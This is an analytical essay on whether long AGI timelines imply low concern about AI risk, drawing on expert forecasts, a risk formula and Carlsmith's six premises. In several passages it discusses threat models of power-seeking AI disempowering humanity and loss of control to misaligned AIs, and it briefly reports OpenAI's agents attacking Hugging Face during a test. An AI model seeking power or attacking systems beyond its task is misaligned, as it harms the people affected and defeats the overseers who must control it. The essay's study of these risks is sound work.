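# Whether long AGI timelines among AI insiders imply low concern about AI risk

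## Two separate questions: when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is

Yann LeCun and Andrej Karpathy, two well-known AI builders, have both doubted that machines will soon match people at most intellectual work. LeCun does not fear human extinction from AI, but Karpathy worries about people gradually losing control of AI systems and no longer understanding what they do.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 after twelve years to build a startup, AMI Labs. In June 2026 he told the VivaTech conference that the next year would bring no "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). LeCun also says he has "zero concerns" about extinction, according to an October article by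 Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he thought it would take about ten years to build AI agents that could work like an employee or an intern (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He also said the most likely outcome was a slow loss of control and understanding.

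When human-level AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be are separate questions. The people who build AI systems can expect it to take decades and still be very worried about it. Most of the words people use for timing or danger are loose enough to blur the two, which makes it easy to mistake a long timeline for a sign of low concern.

### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but forecasters differ on the precise definition. Karpathy uses the one he remembers from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. He complains that people now leave out physical work, which he guesses narrows the definition to 10 or 20% of the economy. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines AGI by its effects, as AI that is powerful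 enough to take over the world if its goals went wrong and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Two people can therefore expect the same machines in the same years but give different dates for AGI, because one uses a stricter definition.

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. Most people quote only the median, the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, and Ord shows how much this omits. His example is the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AGI soon, held earlier in 2026 for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's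 own median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

An insider is someone who works in, founded or recently left a company that develops AI. Insiders see systems before the public does, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also have money and reputations at stake. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion on the premise that its rivals are wrong to rely on large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting text and underlie today's chatbots. In a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, LeCun acknowledged that working at Meta influenced his opinion to some extent.

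An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control over the future from which humanity never recovers. Conditional risk is the probability of such a catastrophe given that AGI arrives. The informal term p(doom) means a person's overall probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and people often state it without a date. A low p(doom) may therefore come from confidence that AGI will be safe or from confidence that it won't arrive within the period the speaker has in mind, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

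"Loss of control", a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or understand the AI systems that shape events, is also an ambiguous term. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use "no longer in control" as a euphemism for everyone dying, while others mean a gradual weakening of human influence. Mowshowitz also lists several events that a "timeline" can refer to, including an AI with some particular capability, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and the death of every person. These events could be years apart.

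An exchange from November 2026 shows how quickly such distinctions get lost. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the host introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill us all within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control within a couple of years to misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals depart from what people intended). The correction replaces death with loss of control and adds a condition, and both changes matter when comparing his estimate with someone else's.

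"Concern" is also ambiguous. It can mean thinking that catastrophe is likely, thinking that somebody ought to act soon, or supporting a policy such as a pause in development. Kokotajlo's partner in that conversation, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, shows that a person can be concerned in one sense and not another. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He puts the chance that runaway improvement will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but by Patel's account he and Kokotajlo agree that the situation is already crazy enough for society to need a plan that makes sense.

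Other combinations are possible. Someone might put the conditional risk at 30% but feel no urgency because she expects AGI in 2090 and can't think of anything useful to do before 2070. Someone else might think extinction very unlikely but still want strict licensing of AI companies because he worries about cyberattacks. Either person's answer to "Are you concerned about AI?" would be misleading.

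### Three readings of "imply"

The claim that long timelines imply low concern is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that a long timeline entails low risk, that it justifies low concern, or that people who expect a long timeline tend to have low concern. Different evidence is relevant to each meaning.

Long AGI timelines don't entail low concern about AI risk, because someone can consistently believe both that AGI is far off and that it will probably end in disaster when it comes. An engineer who expects AGI in 2070 and puts the risk of disaster at 40% if it arrives may be wrong about both, but she hasn't contradicted herself. This is a point of logic, so it holds whether or not anyone has such views, and opinion surveys have no bearing on it.

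The claim that long timelines justify low concern is about priorities. It holds that even if the danger is real, it is distant enough that people can reasonably spend their effort on other things for now. Whether that is right depends on how long it takes to develop and adopt adequate safeguards. Thirty years is ample if the safeguards take five, but tight if they take twenty-five and nobody has begun. It also depends on whether work done today would still be useful for the systems of 2050, and on what else the same people and money could do. The relevant evidence is how safety research progresses and how slowly institutions move, and insiders' feelings are at best a hint.

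Whether long timelines predict low concern is an empirical question. If an insider expects AGI in 2045, judging from that date alone whether they are likely to be relaxed about the risk requires data on many people who have given both a date and an estimate of danger. LeCun and Karpathy can't settle the question, because two famous cases are consistent with either a strong correlation or none.

Long timelines and low concern might also be correlated without anyone inferring the danger from the date. A researcher who finds LLMs unimpressive may give a later date for AGI and, separately, find LLMs less frightening. LeCun has offered roughly this account of why he parted ways with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him. He told TIME that Hinton began to worry because Hinton rates LLMs' intelligence more highly than LeCun does and is more optimistic about how far they will go.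 This is LeCun's explanation of a colleague he disagrees with, so it shouldn't carry much weight, but it does describe how short timelines and worry could occur together. LeCun himself is unworried for a different reason, which is that he believes intelligence brings no desire to dominate, and whether that is true doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

### What counts as long

The detailed forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecasters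 also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their biggest single reason was a report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at less than 4%. Their earlier updates had been much smaller. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher jumped from about 2030 to 2027. Since that change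 rested largely on one report, another report could move the median again. The forecasters say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Mowshowitz, who shares their alarm, still puts the 2027 date at somewhat under 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts at the slow end, collected in April and May 2026 from AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. They were forecasting the arrival of a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100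 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

The 50% chance of arrival by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives at all. Multiplying it by the 80% chance of arrival this century gives about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. On these figures, the chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different experts.

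Differences in definition explain little of the gap between the camps. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI that is better than top human experts, which is a higher standard of skill than the panel's, but it omits the panel's conditions about price and commercial release. Timing explains a little more of the gap, since the panel answered six months before METR's report. Even so, one camp gives roughly even odds for 2027 to something the other expects around the middle of the century.

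Neither camp says that AGI is too remote to put a date on, though that used to be a respectable opinion. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the change in an April 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, and wrote that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring" (Toner, 2025). Before ChatGPT, Toner recalls, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years. Those with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30, and some dismissed the whole subject as science fiction. In 2016, one 8,500-word post defended the idea that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

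By that older standard, most of today's sceptics have short timelines. Karpathy's decade, counted from October 2025, ends in 2035. He told Patel that his outlook was pessimistic compared with the industry's, and Fortune (2025) quotes him saying it differs from many public predictions by a factor of five to ten. Ord's 2038 and Erdil's 2040 also fall within 20 years. Even the expert panel's 2050 was only 24 years away when the panel gave it. Ord points to a graph of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, where the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. In 2026, "long timeline" can reasonably mean a median forecast at least ten years from the date of the statement.

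The shift has been sharpest among people who follow AI closely. A commenter under the reposted essay described a room full of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them and answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest AI, and added that AI people might not know physics.

### Four combinations

Combining the arrival date (early or late) with the level of concern (high or low) gives four positions, but real people don't fit neatly into them. Kokotajlo is the easiest to place. In his remark about geniuses in a data center, LeCun rules out next year but gives no median date, so he is expressing timeline scepticism, a doubt that AGI will come soon, more than a long timeline in the strict sense. He is also a clear case of risk dismissal, the view that catastrophe from advanced AI is too improbable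 to deserve serious effort.

Karpathy's entry reflects his views at the time of the interview. Within about two months, he had changed his mind about coding agents. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) contrasts the "slop" of October with the "alien tools" of December, and *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) quotes him saying in December that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In May 2026 he joined the Anthropic team that trains the company's models. *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he will work on using the company's model Claude to speed up that research. His December remarks are about programming tools and don't include a new date for AGI.

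Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, is the weakest example. In November 2023 he told the New York Times DealBook Summit that AGI could arrive within five years, but he meant software that performs about as well as ordinary people on tests, a much lower bar than the others use. In June 2025 he dismissed Amodei's warnings about AI and said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says.

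| | High concern | Low concern |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (November 2026) | Jensen Huang, Nvidia (2023 on the date, 2025 on the danger) |
| **AGI late** | Andrej Karpathy, before he joined Anthropic (October 2025) | Yann LeCun, AMI Labs (2026) |

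## How an arrival date enters an estimate of risk

An arrival date is only part of an estimate of risk. A forecaster also has to judge how dangerous AGI would be once it arrived, and how much harm weaker systems could do before then. To estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe by some year H, she can take the years one at a time. For each year, she multiplies the probability that AGI arrives in that year by the probability that an arrival then would lead to catastrophe. She adds up the results for every year up to H, and then adds the risk from systems short of AGI. In symbols, with the sum running over every year t up to H:

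R(H) = Σ p(t) × r(t) + b(H)

R(H) is p(doom) by a specified date. The yearly values of p(t) make up the forecaster's timeline. The conditional risk r(t) can change from year to year, because the safeguards and governments of 2070 may be very different from today's. The term b(H) covers catastrophes before AGI or without it, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with the help of a narrower system. Restricting b(H) to those cases avoids counting any catastrophe twice.

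The formula assumes that harm follows soon after arrival. The slow loss of control that Karpathy expects might take decades, so an arrival in 2068 could lead to a catastrophe after 2070, which a forecast ending in 2070 would not count. A stricter version would replace r(t) with the probability of catastrophe by year H given arrival in year t, which is lower when t is close to H.

If harm follows quickly and r is the same for every year, the formula simplifies to R(H) = r × P(H) + b(H), where P(H) is the probability that AGI arrives by year H. The timeline then affects the AGI part of the risk only through P(H).

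### A worked example

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel can supply the timeline. It gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming AGI does arrive this century, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these three chances by 80% gives the overall chance of arrival by that date. The panel's arrival forecasts don't include a conditional risk, so the 10% in this table is only an illustration. b(H) is zero to keep the sums simple.

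| Year H | Chance that AGI has arrived | Risk if r is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 2% |
| 2050 | 40% | 4% |
| 2065 | 60% | 6% |
| 2100 | 80% | 8% |

The arrival figures are approximate because they are products of medians and because the panel forecast when its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives.

An invented forecaster who expects AGI much sooner gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2039 and 95% by 2100, but she trusts engineers to keep AGI under control and sets r at 1%. Her risk is 0.6% by 2039 and 0.95% by 2100. The slower forecaster in the table puts the risk more than three times as high by 2039 and more than eight times as high by 2100. To match the slower forecaster's 8% by 2100, she would have to raise r to about 8.4%. Nearly all of their disagreement about the century's risk comes from r, because their chances of arrival by 2100 are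 close.

### What a later date lowers

If new evidence leads the slower forecaster to move every date back by 11 years, her chance of AGI by 2050 falls from 40% to 20%, and her risk by 2050 falls from 4% to 2%. Her risk by 2100 falls much less, from 8% to about 7.4%. This assumes that the last 20 percentage points of her original forecast were spread evenly between 2065 and 2100, so that the delay pushes about six of them past the end of the century. A longer timeline therefore gives her good reason to relax if she cares only about what happens by 2050, but very little if she cares about the whole century.

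A long timeline would imply low risk over the century if it meant that AGI would never arrive, and if b(H) were also small. The panel gives a 20% chance that its members won't agree AGI exists before 2100, which makes the risk from AGI only a fifth lower than if its arrival were certain.

The inference would also hold if r fell steeply with time. Suppose r is 10% for an arrival by 2039, 5% between then and 2050, 2% between 2050 and 2065, and 0.5% after that. Each of these periods contains 20 percentage points of the slower forecaster's probability, so her risk by 2100 is 2% + 1% + 0.4% + 0.1%, or 3.5%. Someone who agreed with her about r and about the 80% chance by 2100, but ruled out AGI before 2065, would get 0.4%. That person's estimate is low because of the late date, but only because they also believe that AGI arriving after 2065 would be a twentieth as risky as AGI arriving by 2039,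 which is a claim about what people will do with the extra years.

A later arrival can even raise b(H), because it leaves more years in which powerful systems short of AGI could cause a catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, separated timing from danger, which published estimates don't always do. He split the risk by 2070 into six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using models of the world accurate enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve.

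The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith compared their May 2023 medians with his original figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
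| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six are true | about 5% | 1% |

Only the premise about what people can build by 2070 concerns timing, and Carlsmith gives it 65%. His other five probabilities multiply to about 8%, which corresponds to r. He encourages readers who disagree with the 65% to substitute their own figure. A reader who puts the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 30% gets a total risk of about 2.4%, and one who puts it at 100% gets about 8%.

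Carlsmith says that choosing a later year than 2070, or assuming that sufficiently advanced systems arrive, would raise his estimate. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right. His main arguments don't require the systems to arrive within any particular period, although he notes that the date can affect how much evidence today's systems provide about future ones. His 8% is an average over arrivals at different times. On the difficulty of building safe systems, he remarks that 50 years is a long time to make progress, which suggests he might have given a higher r for an arrival in 2030.

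In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note doesn't give new figures for the six premises. With the old figures for the other five, even certainty that APS systems will arrive by 2070 gives only about 8%. Earlier timelines therefore can't explain the whole increase, so he must also have raised his estimate for another premise or given more weight to scenarios that the premises leave out.

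None of these figures is precise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project objects to the structure of the estimate. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that asking how people might avoid catastrophe, rather than how they might reach a state in which it is extremely unlikely, may bias estimates downwards. Carlsmith acknowledges that a long chain of premises can also push the total down, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. He got about 5% again with a three-premise version, but he didn't think this did much to remove the bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

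The superforecasters resemble the hypothetical forecaster with the early date, because they thought dangerous systems more likely to arrive by 2070 than Carlsmith did but thought catastrophe much less likely. Part of the gap is moral, because Carlsmith regards whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe as largely a philosophical question. Multiplying medians can also misstate the overall probability. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%.

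In the same project, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half the chance they gave for APS systems. Carlsmith points out that the two answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but he wonders whether the difference justifies such a large gap. If it does, these forecasters expect systems capable of dangerous power-seeking to arrive well before AGI. Any catastrophe those systems caused before AGI would belong in b(H), and a long AGI timeline wouldn't rule it out.

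They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying that by their 40% chance of AGI gives 2.4%, which is higher than the 1% chance they gave of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The two questions describe slightly different events, but the comparison suggests that they expect much of the danger to come long after AGI arrives.

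Sceptical and concerned forecasters both gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, but the sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts. They worked in teams, and the institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the teams mainly argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it had a plausible way to kill everyone. Those who doubted that AI could kill everyone argued that millions of people in remote places would be difficult to reach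 and that humans would probably defend themselves.

Tournament participants gave only outright forecasts of AI extinction risk, meaning the chance that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000 by a given year. Only some of them answered a later survey, which collected forecasts that assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. The table gives each group's median and, for the survey, compares the conditional forecasts with the same respondents' outright forecasts.

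| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| **All who forecast in the tournament** | | |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| **Survey respondents only** | | |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

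The outright forecasts depend heavily on the year. The superforecasters' figure for 2100 is more than twelve times their figure for 2050, so quoting either without its date would misrepresent how worried they were.

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 roughly quadruples the superforecasters' risk by 2100 and triples the experts'. The formula implies an increase, since the assumption removes any doubt about arrival, but part of it may come from the wording. Tournament forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, while survey respondents estimated the chance of human extinction with no cause specified. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 are 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts in all fields. These match the survey's conditional answers, although they come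 from somewhat different groups. The jump from 0.225% to 1% is therefore weak evidence of how much the superforecasters' fear of AI depended on their timelines.

The survey also asked about "transformative AI", which it defined by a year in which the world's real GDP is more than 15% above its previous record. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if that happened by 2070, and AI experts put it at 3%. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, another write-up of the tournament, reports that superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance of arriving by 2070 and experts gave it 16%. Multiplying timing by conditional risk gives about 0.04% for superforecasters and 0.5% for experts, which are about a sixth and a quarter, respectively, of the same groups' outright forecasts. The rest could come from transformative AI that arrives after 2070, from AI that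 kills people without first producing such rapid growth, or from the error in multiplying medians.

The timing figures are also old. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of expert forecast, reports that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. If a superforecaster raised her probability of transformative AI by 2070 from 3.8% to 40% and kept the conditional risk at 1%, her estimate of the risk from AI arriving by then would rise from about 0.04% to 0.4%, even though she considered AI no more dangerous than before.

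It is uncertain how much weight the absolute numbers deserve. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion barely moved either side, and they caution that even skilled forecasters can anticipate only so much about unprecedented events. The format of a question can also greatly affect the answers. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities or already had views on the subject.

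Hadshar reports that the superforecasters, despite their low estimates, gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among existential risks. The experts did the same. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the closing survey, which asked them to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes.

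## The argument that AGI is too distant to worry about

Someone can accept that AGI might be very dangerous and still think it is too early to do anything about it. This argument depends entirely on when AGI will arrive. Most other arguments for low concern are about what AI will be like or how well people will control it, so they would apply just as well if AGI arrived next year.

### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

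The best-known version comes from Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera. In an interview in early 2015, when he worked at the Chinese search company Baidu, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. A Martian colony might one day be crowded and polluted, he said, but nobody can do anything productive about that now. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or even thousands of years, which was too far away for him to know how to work on it.

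Ng kept using the comparison. At a San Francisco conference in March 2016, he added that he had no objection to committees studying the problem but didn't want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016). *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". That version makes a claim about how long the solution will take as well as how far away the problem is.

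Ng still thinks AGI is a long way off. In November 2025 he wrote in his company's newsletter, The Batch (2025), that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can is "still decades away or longer". He said much the same in Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). The AI Corner (2026), a newsletter that summarised an interview he gave in August, lists two tasks he thinks AI can't yet do: write a PhD thesis after the equivalent of five years' study, and learn to drive a truck through unfamiliar rainforest after tens of minutes of practice. This definition is so demanding that an AI system could fail the truck test and still be very good at hacking.

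When Ng discusses extinction, though, he no longer relies on AGI being distant. In his December 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he made a rough calculation of the risk over the next 100 years. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 0.1%, the chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1%, and the chance that it then gains the means to kill everyone at less than 1%. Multiplied together, these give a risk of less than one in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he said he believed the risk was vanishingly small. The calculation does not depend on when AGI arrives. He based the 0.1% partly on the claim that today's systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid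 harm, which would be just as good a reason if AGI were two years away.

Ng's statements in 2026 follow the same pattern. In September he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In October he said that talk of wiping out humanity was ridiculous because "technology just doesn't work that way" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make*). Like LeCun, he compared AI to aircraft, which engineers made safer by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. Ng also accuses AI companies of promoting fear to impress investors and keep out competitors, which may be true of some of them but has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

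Ng's dismissal therefore no longer rests on distance, and it never rested on distance alone. Even in 2015 he said he saw no realistic path from the software he was building to software that turned evil. His estimate has since shortened from hundreds or thousands of years to decades, yet he is no more worried. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the older one was for evil AI and the newer one is for AGI, but if his lack of worry had depended on the date, he would probably have become at least a little more worried.

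### What the argument assumes

Ng has other reasons, but that doesn't make the argument from distance wrong. Besides a late date for AGI, the argument requires that people will get reliable warning, that they can build safeguards quickly once the warning comes, that most work done before then is wasted, and that other problems are a better use of the effort. These conditions are all plausible for overpopulation on Mars. Anyone could see the colony filling up, the settlers could turn away new ships, plans drawn up today would probably suit the real colony badly, and people on Earth need help now.

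The best reason to expect warning before AI becomes dangerous is that weaker versions of a dangerous ability usually come first. Ng argued to the Senate that before AI lets a poorly funded terrorist group design a dangerous organism, it will probably let well-funded drug companies create numerous cures quickly and cheaply, and everyone will notice the cures. By the same reasoning, clumsy attempts by AI systems to escape human control should come before competent ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face during a test. The attack served as a warning, and Ng says OpenAI and others now take the security of AI agents much more seriously.

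Safeguards might also come quickly because engineers work faster on a machine they can test. Nobody could have found the faults in an airliner before one was built. Once a danger is obvious, it tends to attract money and talented people, and politicians who ignored it have a reason to act.

The argument that early work is wasted is strongest if AGI will be very different from current systems. In 2015 Ng thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. At Davos in 2026, according to unofficial summaries on Stellar Moments, he said it would require breakthroughs that nobody can yet identify. Researchers can't test a control method on a machine whose design nobody knows, and they may spend ten years on a method that the eventual design makes irrelevant.

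Ng told the Senate that Congress and the White House have limited capacity to deal with AI, so fears of extinction may distract them from products that are already risky. He also said some students were avoiding the field because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, agrees that there are many real risks but argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse.

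### The alien message

A well-known reply to the argument appeared slightly before Ng's interview, in a 2014 article for the Independent by Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. They doubted that people would simply tell the aliens to call when they got here, but thought people were treating AI more or less that way. In Russell's later version, the aliens email the United Nations and get an out-of-office reply.

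The analogy works well against the idea that a few decades is a reason to do nothing, but less well against Ng's 2015 view, since he expected AGI to take centuries. His current view, that AGI is decades away or longer, is much closer to the aliens' timeline. The analogy also assumes that something more powerful than humanity is definitely coming. Someone who thinks people will decide what goals AI has, or that AGI may never arrive, can reasonably answer that we have no such assurance about AI.

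In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell thought a better Mars comparison would be a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe or eat. The change matters because companies are trying to build AGI, whereas nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars. He also argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in fifty years, people wouldn't wait until the forty-ninth year to start working on a solution, because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take.

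Russell makes these arguments even though he said in February that AGI was still several major breakthroughs away, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026).

### Whether anyone will sound the alarm

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed the assumption that there will be reliable warning before AGI arrives. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. He argued that smoke is ambiguous, so people look to one another to decide whether they would seem foolish for reacting. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable for everyone to leave at once. Yudkowsky argued that AGI will have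 no equivalent, so anyone who waits for general agreement that it is time to act will probably still be waiting when AGI is very close.

Yudkowsky also argued that experts are unreliable judges of how far away a technology is, even when they are working on it themselves. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. Yudkowsky concluded that AGI would probably look far away to many people until shortly before it arrived, not that it was near. His examples are selected, and plenty of experts have been right that something was distant. The examples show that confident experts can be badly wrong, but not how often.

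The reactions to events in 2026 partly bear him out. In September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe, now saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A week later Ng called such warnings science fiction. Ng sees engineering problems in the Hugging Face attack, while others see evidence that AI companies are losing control of their systems. Still, NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to pace development and add safeguards. A warning can clearly prompt some people to act without convincing everyone, but it is much less clear that this would be enough.

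In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Ng proposes a test that might serve as an agreed signal. A judge gives a computer several days of remote work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The judge can choose any job and doesn't reveal it beforehand, so companies can't train their systems for it. Ng wants the test to deflate hype, and it might do that well, but it would come too late as a warning because a system that passed would already be AGI.

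Forecasts can provide earlier warning, but they change quickly. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he was saying two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Anyone who planned, based on his forecasts, to start work when AGI was five years away would have missed that point. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously, so his forecasts may not be neutral estimates of how far away AGI is.

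Expecting good warning of AGI is also in tension with thinking early safety work is wasted. If AGI needs a breakthrough that nobody can identify, researchers can't design safeguards around it, but they also can't tell how close it is, so they shouldn't count on being warned.

### How quickly safeguards could arrive

The pace of legislation is one indication of how slowly safeguards can arrive. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and California passed SB 53, a fairly light law requiring transparency from AI companies, in September 2025. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* uses this gap of nearly three years to question whether governments could pass stricter rules in less time. This is only one case, and frightened legislators might act much faster. But requiring companies to publish information doesn't make any system safe, so making AI systems safe would presumably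 take longer than passing such a law.

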